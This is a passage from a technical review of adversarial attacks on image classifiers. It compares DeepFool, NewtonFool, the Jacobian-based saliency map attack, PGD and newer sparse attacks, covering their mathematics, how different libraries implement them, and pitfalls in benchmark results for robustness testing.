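| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 (50 ms) | 0.39 (10 ms) | 0.12 (over 2 s) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 (220 ms) | 0.13 (50 ms) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 (510 ms) | 0.035 (50 ms) | not tested |
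| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | not tested |

The ImageNet times come from a graphics card and the others from a laptop's processor. DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. Its perturbations were only slightly smaller than those from the Szegedy group's method, but it found them more than 30 times as fast.

The gap between DeepFool and the gradient sign method is widest on GoogLeNet, where DeepFool's perturbation relative to the size of the image is 1.9×10⁻³, compared with 4.7×10⁻² for the gradient sign method, a factor of 25. For an image whose pixel values have a root mean square of 128, DeepFool typically changes each value by about a quarter of a grey level, while the gradient sign method changes it by about six.

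The comparison overstates DeepFool's advantage, however. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used one ε for the gradient sign method across a whole dataset, the smallest that fooled 90 per cent of the images. Most images therefore received a larger change than they needed, while DeepFool fitted its perturbation to each one. The gradient sign method also changes every pixel by the same amount, which suits L∞ but not L2. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that, on the four smaller networks, it needed 1.9 to 3 times as much change as DeepFool in L∞, compared with 3.5 to 5 times in L2.

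They also trained these four networks for five more passes through the data, using only attacked images. Training on DeepFool's images raised the robustness of the MNIST networks by 50 per cent and that of Network in Network by about 40 per cent, measured with DeepFool itself. Training on images from the gradient sign method could lower robustness, and it raised Network in Network's error on ordinary test images from 11.5 to 21.2 per cent.

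Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that the perturbations were too large. To check, they doubled and tripled DeepFool's perturbations before training, and robustness fell. This supports their explanation, though brief retraining on attacked images alone differs from adversarial training.

Another of their experiments shows that a crude attack can give a misleading measure of robustness. They retrained Network in Network at a lower learning rate on adversarial images made with the gradient sign method, then measured its robustness after each epoch with both that method and DeepFool. The gradient sign method exaggerated the improvement and missed an initial loss of robustness that DeepFool detected.

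### Why the smallest change is not guaranteed

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say plainly that DeepFool is greedy and may not reach the smallest perturbation. A classifier with two pixels is enough to show why. Let a and b be the changes to the pixels, in some convenient unit, and let the margin be

m = 1 − a − 4b²

At the original image, where a and b are both zero, the gradient is (−1, 0), so DeepFool changes only the first pixel and reaches the boundary at a = 1. The boundary also has a closer point, 0.48 from the original image, where a is 0.125 and b is about 0.47. DeepFool misses it because very small changes to the second pixel have almost no effect on the margin, so the gradient at the original image doesn't reflect the large effect of bigger changes.

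DeepFool can also miss the nearest boundary point when it takes several steps. Each step is the shortest route from the current image to the linearised boundary, but the sum of these steps need not be the shortest route from the original image. At the nearest boundary point, the perturbation must be parallel to the margin's gradient, because otherwise sliding along the boundary would shorten it. DeepFool never checks this condition, and some later generalisations add steps that bring the perturbation closer to satisfying it. Satisfying it still doesn't guarantee the smallest perturbation, because the point a = 1 in the example meets the condition but is twice as far from the original as the nearest boundary point.

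The scale of the logits can disable PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but it doesn't affect DeepFool. Multiplying every logit by 10,000 multiplies both fₗ and wₗ by 10,000, and that factor cancels in the step. DeepFool still needs informative gradients, because where the logits are flat it divides by a number close to zero and steps much too far.

Nobody can compute the true minimum perturbation to check how close an attack comes to it, so Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (*Foolbox*, 2017) advise testers to run as many attacks as possible and keep the smallest perturbation found for each image.

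### Later minimum-change attacks

Unlike DeepFool, most attacks now available keep shrinking the perturbation after the label has changed. Carlini and Wagner's attack of 2016 minimises the squared L2 size plus a penalty that applies until the label is wrong, and it searches for the penalty weight that gives the smallest perturbation. Foolbox by default allows nine rounds of this search, with up to 10,000 steps each. The attacker can also choose how far past the boundary to stop by setting a "confidence", the margin, in logits, by which the new label must lead.

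The Decoupled Direction and Norm attack, from Rony (2019), *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks*, avoids the slow search over penalty weights. It follows the gradient of the cross-entropy while holding the perturbation at a set length. It shortens that length whenever the image is misclassified and lengthens it otherwise, by 5 per cent at a time in Foolbox. The Fast Minimum-Norm attack uses a similar adjustable limit and has versions for L0, L1, L2 and L∞. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge's 2019 attack starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and follows the decision boundary towards the original image.

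The attack most similar to DeepFool is FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. Like DeepFool, it steps to a linearised boundary and overshoots, but it also takes account of where the original image lies and moves back towards it whenever the classifier mislabels the current image. Torchattacks, a PyTorch library, sets the overshoot to 1.05 and the backward step to 0.9, so each backward step keeps nine tenths of the perturbation.

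### NewtonFool lowers one probability

NewtonFool applies Newton's method to a softmax probability instead of a difference between logits. In *Objective Metrics and Gradient Descent Algorithms for Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Jang, Wu and Jha (2017) make what they call an aggressive assumption, that there is an image close to the original for which the network gives the original class a probability near zero. The attack searches for this image by reducing the probability of the original class.

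Let p be the probability of the original label at the current image and g its gradient. To lower p by δ, the shortest step to first order is

d = −δ · g / ‖g‖²

which is the general formula with p − δ as the target value. The attack then has to choose δ. Aiming straight for a probability of zero would be a mistake, because a probability cannot go below zero. Any point where it reached zero would be a minimum, with a gradient of zero, and Newton's method loses its fast convergence there. Jang and colleagues use this rule instead:

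δ = min( η‖x₀‖‖g‖, p − 1/K )

where x₀ is the original image, K is the number of classes and η is a setting, 0.01 in their experiments.

The term p − 1/K sets the target for p at 1/K. The K probabilities add up to one, so the largest is at least 1/K, and a class with a probability below 1/K cannot be the predicted one. The attack should therefore never need to lower p beyond 1/K. A smaller reduction is usually enough, since with ten classes another class can have the highest probability while p is still just under one half.

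The other term limits the length of the step. Because d has length δ/‖g‖, requiring δ ≤ η‖x₀‖‖g‖ means that no step can be longer than η times the length of the original image. NewtonFool needs this limit because the softmax flattens out at large margins. In a two-class network with a margin of 10, the probability falls by only 0.000045 for each unit of margin, but has to fall by about 0.5 to reach the decision boundary. A pure Newton step would be sized to lower the margin by about 11,000, when lowering it by 10 is enough. DeepFool avoids this problem by working with logits.

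The smaller of the two terms sets the step. Far from the boundary that is usually the step limit, and close to it, the target term. Nicolae and colleagues describe the target term as dominating while p is well above 1/K, but this is true only in the sense that it is the larger term, so it does not set the step.

On the four-pixel row, p is 0.50375 and K is 2, so the target term is 0.00375. The gradient of the probability is p(1 − p)w, or about 0.25w, and the row has a length of about 1.004, which makes the limit term 0.0177. The target term is smaller, and the step is

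d = −0.00375 · 0.25w / (0.0625 · 50) = −0.0003w

This is DeepFool's step before the overshoot. NewtonFool has no overshoot, so it ends within a millionth of the boundary, while DeepFool continues to a margin of −0.0003.

If the row started further from the boundary, with a margin of 1, DeepFool would still reach the boundary in one step. NewtonFool could lower the margin by only 0.071 per step, so it would need fourteen full steps and a short fifteenth. On other networks, NewtonFool's step limit is loose. One per cent of the image's length is about five times DeepFool's average perturbation on GoogLeNet, so a single NewtonFool step could move such an image well past the boundary.

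With more than two classes, the directions differ as well. The gradient of the original label's probability works out as

∇pₜ = pₜ · Σₖ pₖ (∇zₜ − ∇zₖ)

so NewtonFool moves towards all the rival classes at once, weighting each by its probability. In the earlier example with classes A and B, A is 2.7 times as likely as B but has a gradient difference a quarter as long. Its pull is therefore about two thirds of B's, and NewtonFool heads between the two while DeepFool heads straight for B. NewtonFool needs the gradient of only one probability per step, however, which is the main reason Jang and colleagues found it faster than DeepFool.

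Because NewtonFool uses probabilities, it can also fail as PGD does on networks with very large logits. If the four-pixel margin were 150, the gradient of the probability would be zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and the step formula would divide zero by zero.

Jang and colleagues sketch an extension that would lower the probabilities of several labels and raise others in the same step. Each label would contribute one linearised equation, and the attack would use the shortest perturbation that satisfies them all. The extension would allow targeted attacks, but they did not implement it.

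### What happened to the confidence

Jang and colleagues tested the basic attack on MNIST digits and on GTSRB, a set of photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They ran ten rounds on each dataset. For each round, they randomly chose 50 images of every digit, or 20 images of each of six signs picked for their variety of shape and colour. NewtonFool changed the classifier's label for every image.

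| Images | Attacked | Mislabelled | Mean confidence before | Mean confidence after | 1/K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.926 | 0.400 | 0.1 |
| GTSRB | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0.896 | 0.245 | 0.023 |

Confidence here means the probability the network assigns to its original label. The perfect success rate is weak evidence of the attack's strength, because each step is limited but the total change is not, and an attack with no limit on the total should eventually flip a label. The networks were not hard targets either. They had no adversarial training and correctly labelled 94.14 per cent of ordinary digits and 86.12 per cent of ordinary signs, compared with 99 per cent of digits for one of the MNIST networks in the DeepFool tests.

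Jang and colleagues stress that NewtonFool greatly reduces the network's confidence, but much of that drop follows from the change of label. Once another class is more probable than the original, the original's probability can be at most 0.5. An image at the MNIST average of 0.400 leaves 0.6 for the other nine classes. Even if all of that belonged to one class, the margin would be only −0.41, so a typical digit ended close to the boundary. The traffic signs may have ended somewhat further past it, since the same calculation for their average of 0.245 allows a margin as low as −1.13.

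### When NewtonFool stops

These averages are well above 1/K, the probability that the rule for δ would eventually reach. Either the attack stopped soon after the label changed or it ran out of steps. The derivation suggests the first, since it assumes at every step that the original label still has the highest probability. But the algorithm Jang and colleagues published runs for a fixed number of steps and never checks the label.

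The version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) that Nicolae and colleagues describe doesn't check for a wrong label either, and continues until it reaches its iteration limit. ART's current documentation gives defaults of 100 iterations and η = 0.01, and mentions no earlier stop. Foolbox's documentation lists the same defaults and also leaves open whether its version stops at the first wrong label.

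If the attack continues, the probability settles near 1/K. Once p drops below 1/K, the term p − 1/K becomes negative, which makes δ negative, and the next step raises the probability again. How far the image ends up past the boundary therefore depends on the number of classes. With two classes, 1/K is one half, which is the boundary itself. On the four-pixel row, 100 steps would leave the margin so close to zero that rounding errors would determine the label.

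With ten classes, an image at p = 0.1 can have a margin as low as −2.2 if a single rival class holds all the remaining probability. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the margin at p = 0.001 can be as low as −6.9. Given the same photograph and network, two programs labelled NewtonFool could therefore return different images, one just past the boundary and the other far beyond it.

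## The Jacobian-based saliency map attack

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes a few pixels a lot to keep the L0 size of the perturbation small, whereas PGD, DeepFool and NewtonFool usually change almost every pixel slightly. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced it as a targeted attack in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. At each step, it scores the pixels by their effect on the logits and changes the two with the best scores.

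### The Jacobian and the saliency map

The Jacobian is a table of derivatives with one row for each class and one column for each pixel value. The entry in row k and column i is ∂zₖ/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the logit of class k changes with pixel value i. For a network that sorts 784-pixel images of digits into ten classes, the table has 7,840 entries.

JSMA reduces each column to two numbers. If c is the label the attacker wants, they are

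αᵢ = ∂z_c/∂xᵢ and βᵢ = Σ ∂zₖ/∂xᵢ over all k ≠ c

so αᵢ is the pixel's effect on the chosen class and βᵢ its total effect on all the others. Two backward passes give both numbers for every pixel, one for z_c and one for the sum of the other logits.

A saliency map scores each pixel by its influence on the output. Researchers first used such maps to visualise how networks reach their predictions. For an attacker who will raise pixel values, Papernot and colleagues define the score as

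Sᵢ⁺ = αᵢ · |βᵢ| if αᵢ ≥ 0 and βᵢ ≤ 0, and 0 otherwise

The first condition excludes pixels that would lower the chosen class's logit when raised. The second excludes pixels that would raise the other logits in total. For an attacker who will lower pixel values, both effects reverse, and so do both conditions:

Sᵢ⁻ = |αᵢ| · βᵢ if αᵢ ≤ 0 and βᵢ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

A weakness of the score is that β sums the changes in all the other classes' logits, regardless of which logit is highest. Suppose raising a pixel adds 1 to the chosen class's logit, adds 2 to the true class's, and subtracts 5 from the logit of a third class that was unlikely to win. Then α is 1 and β is −3, so the pixel passes both conditions, even though raising it increases the true class's lead over the chosen class.

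### The greedy loop

The attack starts with every pixel available and repeats these steps:

1. Compute α and β for every available pixel at the current image.
2. For every pair of available pixels, add their α values and add their β values. Among the pairs that satisfy the two sign conditions, pick the one with the largest product |α · β|.
3. Change both pixels by θ, which is positive for raising and negative for lowering.
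4. Remove a pixel from the search once it reaches black or white.
5. Stop when the network gives the chosen label, when no pair qualifies, or when the share of changed pixels reaches a limit Υ.

Papernot and colleagues use pairs because very few single pixels meet both conditions. In their illustration, one pixel has α = 5 and β = 0.1, and another has α = −0.5 and β = −6. The first fails because it slightly raises the other classes, and the second because it slightly lowers the chosen one. Together they have α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, so they meet both conditions, with a high score of 26.55. Larger groups would let more pixels offset each other in this way, but the number of combinations grows quickly.

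With θ = 1, a single increase turns a pixel white and removes it from the search. The attack never undoes a change, even if later changes make it unnecessary.

The four-pixel classifier shows how coarse these steps are. Suppose the attacker lowers one pixel at a time with θ = −1, and the two logits move by equal amounts in opposite directions. The scores are 2.25, 9, 0 and 0.25, so the attack picks the second pixel and takes it from 128 to 0. This lowers the margin by 6 × 128/255, or 3.01, to about −3.0, although lowering the pixel by one grey level would have been enough to flip the label. The perturbation has an L0 size of 1, but its L2 and L∞ sizes are both 128 grey levels, while DeepFool flipped the same label with an L2 size of 0.55.

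Choosing pixels in pairs can also weaken the attack. If the attacker raises pixels instead, only the third qualifies by itself, and making it white brings the margin to −0.98. The pair rule requires a second pixel, and only the fourth leaves the sums with the right signs. Raising the fourth pixel increases the margin, so the pair reaches only −0.48.

### Logits or probabilities

Papernot and colleagues differentiate the logits because the softmax produces extreme derivatives, which made their saliency maps less accurate. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) differentiates the probabilities instead. Nicolae and colleagues point out that the search then needs much less computation. Because probabilities add up to one, any gain for the chosen class is an equal loss for the others combined, so β is always −α. The best pair of pixels to raise is therefore the two with the largest α.

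The saving is large because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of pixel values. A 784-pixel digit image has 306,936 pairs. A photograph sized for Inception v3 has 268,203 values and about 36 billion pairs, which the attack has to score again at every step. Storing a four-byte score for each pair would take 144 gigabytes. When the attack uses probabilities, it only has to find the two largest of 268,203 numbers. The original reason for using pairs also no longer applies, since any pixel with a positive α satisfies both conditions by itself.

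JSMA can fail when it uses probabilities, because their gradients vanish when the network is very confident. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, tested this on networks trained with defensive distillation. This defence divides the logits by a constant during training, here 100, and drops the division afterwards, which leaves very large logits. Versions of JSMA that used probabilities changed the label of 0.1 per cent of MNIST digits, while versions that used logits changed at least 98.7 per cent.

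On a comparable network without the defence, both versions succeeded on every digit when increasing pixel values to reach a chosen label, but the probability version changed 17.9 pixels on average and the logit version 52.0. The weakness of β may explain part of the difference. The gradient of a probability weights each rival class by its probability, as in NewtonFool, so a class with near-zero probability has little influence on which pixels are chosen.

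### Handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues attacked a LeNet network trained on MNIST. They first took one example of each digit and tried to make the network classify it as each of the other nine, with θ = 1 and no limit on the number of pixels they could change. All 90 attempts succeeded, and each changed between 2 and 108 pixels.

They then attacked 30,000 digits, again with all nine targets, and set Υ to 14.5 per cent, which allows up to 112 pixels to be changed in 56 steps. Of the 270,000 attempts, 97.10 per cent succeeded, changing 4.02 per cent of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. The labels 1 and 7 were the hardest to produce, and 0, 8 and 9 were easy.

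Lowering pixel values worked less well. It succeeded in 64.7 per cent of 9,000 attempts, and the successful attacks changed 3.62 per cent of the pixels. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing pixels takes away information the network needs to recognise any digit. It may also matter that most of an MNIST image is already black, so there are few pixels to lower.

Papernot and colleagues also showed digits to people recruited online. Participants correctly named 95.3 per cent of unaltered digits and about 90 per cent of those with up to 112 changed pixels, but only 71 per cent of those with more. The team concludes that people cannot perceive the perturbation, but the experiment shows only that people can still read the digits, and white dots on a black background are easy to see.

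Software can detect them too. In these tests, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always larger in the attacked digits than in the originals. A median filter removes isolated pixels like these, which differ sharply from their neighbours.

### Attacking without a chosen label

JSMA needs a target label, so the obvious way to make it untargeted is to try every wrong label and keep the result with the fewest changed pixels. This takes nine attacks per image with ten classes and 999 with ImageNet's 1,000. Some software picks a target at random, which requires less computation but may choose a label that is difficult to reach.

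Wiyatno and Xu propose two variants that each need only one run. Their non-targeted version replaces the target class with the true class and reverses the goal. When increasing pixel values, it looks for pairs of pixels that lower the true class's score and raise the combined score of the other classes. It stops at the first wrong label.

Their maximal version also decides at each step whether to raise or lower the pixels. It scores every pair of pixels for every class, including the true one, and picks the pair with the largest |α · β| among those where α and β have opposite signs. It then uses the sign of α to move the pixels in the direction that raises the score of a wrong class or lowers that of the true class. It keeps a record of past changes to avoid moving a pixel back and forth.

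Results differ on which version needs to change the fewest pixels. In the 2018 paper, on the undefended MNIST network, the targeted attack changed 17.9 pixels when given the easiest of the nine targets, the non-targeted version 18.8 and the maximal version 14.1. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures were 15.5, 18.6 and 19.1 changed values, so the maximal version changed the most instead of the fewest. For MNIST, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, report 34.8 for the targeted version, 17.6 for the non-targeted and 14.9 for the maximal, and conclude that the non-targeted version beats even the fastest targeted attack.

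The figure of 34.8 is hard to accept for the easiest target, because Papernot and colleagues needed only about 32 pixels on average across all nine targets, though on a different network. The 2018 numbers are more plausible. In those results, the non-targeted version runs faster but does not change fewer pixels.

### How far each pixel moves

The setting θ determines how much a pixel changes in one step, and implementations of JSMA set it differently. Nicolae and colleagues describe ART's version as accepting any θ, positive or negative. The original experiments used the full range of pixel values, which is also the default in CleverHans and Torchattacks, while Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks* documentation gives a default of a tenth of that range.

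| Implementation | θ | Limit on the change |
|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | 1 | 14.5% of pixels |
| CleverHans | 1 | none below 100% of values |
| Torchattacks | 1 | 10% of pixels |
| Foolbox | 0.1 | 7 changes per pixel, 2,000 iterations |

A step of 0.1 is 25.5 grey levels. A pixel can change at most seven times, so it moves by at most 0.7 of the range, and a black pixel never becomes white. On the four-pixel row, one such step on the second pixel would bring the margin to −0.585 instead of −3.0. With θ = 1, every changed pixel ends at pure black or white, which rounding cannot alter.

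Smaller steps spread the change over more pixels. Wiyatno and Xu ran the maximal version with θ = 1, then with θ = 0.1 and a cap that kept each pixel from moving by more than half the range. On MNIST, the number of changed pixels rose from 14.9 to 31.5, while the L2 size of the change fell from 3.04 to 1.71. On CIFAR-10, the count rose from 17.4 to 23.3 and the L2 size fell from 2.16 to 0.54. Success rates dropped slightly, to about 98 per cent on both datasets.

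Results labelled "JSMA" or "Saliency Map" are comparable only if the settings match. In *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018) ask researchers to report the library version and every setting with their results.

Large pixel changes don't necessarily put the image far beyond the decision boundary. The four-pixel row went well past it because one step lowered the margin by 200 times the necessary amount. Papernot and colleagues' attacks on MNIST took 16 steps on average, and since JSMA stops once the image receives the chosen label, the image passes the boundary only by the last step's excess.

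Wiyatno and Xu's measurements fit this. For the targeted attack on MNIST, they report an average output entropy of 0.79, where higher entropy means the network spreads probability more evenly over the classes. With ten classes and natural logarithms, that average means the winning label's mean probability was at most 0.84. On typical clean digits, the network of Papernot and colleagues gave the winning label a probability of about 0.99.

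### Sparse attacks since JSMA

Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack of 2016 works in the opposite direction from JSMA. It first runs an L2 attack that can change every pixel. It then finds the pixel that seems to contribute least, fixes it at its original value, and runs the attack again on the remaining pixels, repeating this until the attack fails. This lets it drop pixels that turn out to be unnecessary, but it requires many L2 attacks per image.

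Current tests usually let the attacker change up to k pixels to any colour. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) describes sparse-AutoAttack as the standard. This ensemble combines two versions of Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS, a random search that needs no gradients. As *SegPAR* (2026) explains, Sparse-PGD splits the perturbation into a mask, which marks the pixels to change, and a set of values for those pixels. It improves both by gradient steps. Researchers also use Sparse-PGD by itself. *USAD* (2026), a study of how to detect attacked images, tested its detectors on Sparse-PGD images with 10 to 100 changed pixels.

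*Propose with the Gradient* also explains why sparse attacks are difficult. A gradient predicts the effect of small changes, but sparse attacks make large ones, such as taking a pixel from black to white. On nine CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks, the correlation between the predicted and actual effect of changing one more pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28. On five ImageNet networks, it was between −0.21 and 0.04. JSMA relies on such predictions and never checks whether a change helped.

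The paper's own attack, Gradient-guided Random Search, uses the gradient only to choose which changes to try. It starts with k random pixels and repeatedly swaps some of them for others. The gradient makes the attack more likely to add promising pixels and remove weak ones, and its sign sets each new pixel's colour. The attack keeps a swap only if the loss improves, and doesn't try the same pixel again until it has accepted another swap. Without the loss check, the share of images that withstood the attack rose by 9 to 29 percentage points.

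The table shows the share of images that two networks without adversarial training still labelled correctly. The attack could change at most 5 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image and 50 of the 50,176 in an ImageNet image.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 5 pixels | ImageNet, 50 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| GreedyPixel | 61.1% | 42.2% |
| PGD₀ | 23.5% | 48.2% |
| σ-zero | 26.7% | 5.7% |
| Sparse-PGD, better version | 8.7% | 3.7% |
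| Sparse-RS | 6.8% | 5.3% |
| Gradient-guided Random Search | 6.0% | 3.3% |
| sparse-AutoAttack | 5.7% | 2.6% |

PGD₀ is PGD with a projection onto the pixel budget, and σ-zero minimises a smooth approximation of the L0 size. The comparison leaves out JSMA. GreedyPixel is the most similar attack, since it also changes pixels in order of saliency and never revises its choice. However, GreedyPixel computes the order once, on the original image, while JSMA recomputes it at every step.

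*A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also uses a smooth approximation of the L0 norm, but can apply it to single values, whole pixels or groups of adjacent pixels. It reports a 100 per cent success rate on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The grouped version concentrates its changes in connected patches, whereas JSMA can alter scattered pixels.

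## The four attacks compared on the same models

PGD, DeepFool, NewtonFool and JSMA differ in nearly every design choice:

| Attack | What it optimises | Measure of size | When it stops | Gradients per step | Typical change | How far past the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | raises the cross-entropy | limit on L∞ or L2 | after a fixed number of steps | 1 | nearly every value, many by the full ε | as far as ε allows |
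| DeepFool | closes the logit gap to the nearest class | L2 or L∞ | at the first wrong label | one per class considered | nearly every value, slightly | about 2% of the perturbation |
| NewtonFool | lowers the original label's probability | L2, limited per step | after a fixed number of steps, as published | 1 | nearly every value, slightly | barely, or further with many classes if it keeps running |
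| JSMA | raises one logit against the sum of the others | L0 | at the chosen label or the pixel limit | 2 | a few values, often to black or white | whatever the last step adds |

Few experiments run all four attacks on one network. Tang and colleagues ran such an experiment to see how preprocessing affects the finished adversarial images. Jang and colleagues left out PGD when they compared NewtonFool with older attacks, and two larger comparisons leave out NewtonFool. The studies also use different standards to rank attacks, so a method can rank high in one and low in another.

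### Speed

Jang and colleagues report that NewtonFool was up to 49 times faster than DeepFool and up to 800 times faster than JSMA. Both figures are for traffic signs, which have 43 classes. On handwritten digits, which have ten, it was at most 3 times faster than DeepFool and 6 times faster than JSMA. The table gives the range of average times per image across the digits and signs they attacked.

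| Attack | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.18–0.20 s | 0.17–0.20 s |
| NewtonFool | 1.5–2.9 s | 0.56–0.85 s |
| DeepFool | 3.5–7.6 s | 14–119 s |
| JSMA | 4.2–8.7 s | 109–756 s |

Much of the gap comes from the number of classes. Jang and colleagues ran JSMA once for every wrong label, kept the result with the fewest changed pixels and counted the time for all the runs. For the sign behind the 800-fold figure, JSMA took 690 seconds over 42 targets, or about 16 seconds per target, which is roughly 19 times NewtonFool's time. DeepFool computed gradients for all 43 classes. Limiting it to ten classes, the default in Foolbox, would avoid about three quarters of that work.

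DeepFool's average of 119 seconds for one sign is also misleading. The standard deviation is 1,097 seconds, which a single run of about four hours among the 200 images would produce. The other five signs averaged between 14 and 42 seconds.

In these experiments, NewtonFool probably stopped once the label changed, although the published algorithm has no such check. A fixed number of steps on images of equal size should take nearly the same time for each image, but the standard deviation of NewtonFool's running times on the traffic signs was about half the average or more.

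DeepFool appears slower than NewtonFool but faster than most other attacks. Cinà and colleagues counted each attack's forward and backward passes through the network. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's original code averaged 4 forward and 24 backward passes per image, while PGD used nearly all of the 2,000 passes allowed.

### Traces left in the image

Jang and colleagues also wanted to measure how noticeable a perturbation is without favouring the attack that minimises a particular norm, so they used three tools from computer vision that none of the attacks optimises for.

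One is the Canny edge detector, which blurs an image slightly, finds where brightness changes sharply, and thins the result to clean lines. A perturbation that people cannot see should leave the number of edges almost unchanged. Another is the Fourier transform, which rewrites the perturbation as a sum of waves. Jang and colleagues discarded the quarter of the frequencies that are low in both directions and took the Euclidean length of the rest. Averaging their results over the ten digits and the six signs gives:

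| Images | Edges, digits | Edges, signs | High frequencies, digits | High frequencies, signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.4 | 14.2 | – | – |
| Fast gradient sign method | 1.4 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 38.7 |
| JSMA | 2.2 | 15.3 | 44.8 | 68.2 |
| DeepFool | 1.4 | 15.2 | 7.3 | 7.7 |
| NewtonFool | 1.4 | 15.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

JSMA does worst on the digits by both measures, as expected from an attack that puts white dots on a black background. On the signs, it adds only about one edge, while the fast gradient sign method adds nearly six. JSMA's high-frequency score is still the worst on the signs, about ten times NewtonFool's.

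The high-frequency score depends on how large a perturbation is as well as how fine it is, so doubling a perturbation doubles its score. JSMA's changes are large in L2, so its score could be high without a greater share of the change being fine detail. That share matters for smoothing, which mainly removes fine detail.

The third tool, the histogram of oriented gradients, summarises the directions in which brightness changes in each small block of the image, and it ranks the attacks differently. The fast gradient sign method disturbed the digits least, with an average score of about 0.42 against NewtonFool's 0.47, and JSMA disturbed the signs least, at 0.67 against 0.70.

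Jang and colleagues proposed both NewtonFool and this way of judging attacks, so they had an interest in the outcome, and they used only two small networks. NewtonFool's high-frequency scores are 9 per cent below DeepFool's on the digits and 12 per cent below on the signs, differences too small to settle which attack is better. The choice of network is much less likely to explain the gap between these two attacks and JSMA.

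The scores for the fast gradient sign method are only a rough guide to PGD. Jang and colleagues raised ε in steps of 0.001 until the label changed, so each image received about the smallest perturbation that worked for this method. PGD at a fixed ε often perturbs the image more than is necessary to change the label.

### Success rates and faulty code

In 2019, Ling and colleagues published DEEPSEC, a platform that covers 16 attacks and 13 defended models. On MNIST, they reported a success rate of 82.4 per cent for PGD, with an L∞ limit of 0.3, and 76 per cent for JSMA, which could change up to a tenth of the pixels. On these figures, the two attacks look about equally strong.

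*A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models* (Carlini, 2019) attributes much of this to faulty code. JSMA succeeded 95 per cent of the time with the official CleverHans implementation, and earlier work had reported 100 per cent for PGD at the same limit. For the fast gradient sign method, DEEPSEC reported 30.4 per cent, while Carlini reached 66 per cent on the same model with a new implementation.

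The PGD and JSMA figures would not be comparable even if the code were correct. PGD limits the change to each pixel to 0.3, while JSMA limits the number of pixels changed, and neither limit is a stricter version of the other. DEEPSEC nevertheless averaged success rates across attacks that measure the size of a change differently. Carlini points out that this average describes an attacker who picks the measure at random, with a 50 per cent chance of L∞, 45 per cent of L2 and 5 per cent of L0. The results also had no error bars. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's version of the fast gradient sign method 16 times, the success rate had a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, so many of the published differences could be due to chance.

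Ling and colleagues tested the defended models on adversarial images made on an undefended network. This is a static evaluation, although they described it as white-box. They also used only images that had fooled the undefended network, which distorted the ranking. Against an adversarially trained network, an attack that takes a single step towards the least likely class succeeded on 39 per cent of images, while one that takes many small steps towards it succeeded on 16.3 per cent. But the single-step figure covers only 134 images, or about 52 successes, and the iterative figure covers 1,000 images, or 163 successes. The single-step attack is weaker, but its success rate was higher because the images that failed to fool the undefended network had been excluded.

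The same error can affect a test of rounding or smoothing. If a tester counts survival only among images that fooled the unfiltered network, the tester judges the attacks on different sets of images, and an attack that rarely works can look robust.

Results still vary widely between implementations of the same attack. Cinà and colleagues tested the L1 version of Auto-PGD on CIFAR-10. The original code scored 90.9 out of 100 on their main measure, while ART's version scored about 26. ART uses five random starts by default instead of one, which used up the 2,000 allowed passes before the attack could try smaller perturbation budgets. On the undefended network, Foolbox's version of DeepFool changed every label, but ART's changed only 78.1 per cent and also ran out of passes.

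### Attacks built from interchangeable parts

A ranking of complete attacks does not show which of their features matter. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) divides known attacks into a "surface", which turns the network's gradients into a direction, and a "traveler", which moves the image, then recombines the pieces.

The surface has three parts:

- a loss, with four options: the cross-entropy, Carlini and Wagner's loss, the difference of logits ratio, or simply the true class's logit;
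- a saliency map, which can be JSMA's, DeepFool's or none;
- a norm, which can be L0, L2 or L∞.

The traveler can start at the original image or a random point, can use a change of variables that keeps pixel values in range, and uses one of four optimisers. Multiplying the options gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 576 attacks, of which 568 were new. In this scheme, DeepFool's rule for choosing a class and a direction is a saliency map, as is JSMA's. None of the combinations is NewtonFool, because the losses do not include the probability of a single class.

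The JSMA in this study also differs from the original. Its goal is any wrong class instead of a chosen one, and it changes one value at a time, up or down.

On MNIST, Sheatsley and colleagues ran every attack for up to 1,000 steps in ten trials and recorded the budget each attack needed to push accuracy below 1 per cent. The budgets are normalised, and each norm has 192 attacks.

| Norm | Attack | Rank | Budget needed |
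|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | best combination | 1 | 0.10 |
| L0 | JSMA | 30 | 0.17 |
| L2 | best combination | 1 | 0.12 |
| L2 | Carlini and Wagner | 69 | 0.24 |
| L2 | DeepFool | 136 | never below 1% |
| L∞ | best combination | 1 | 0.22 |
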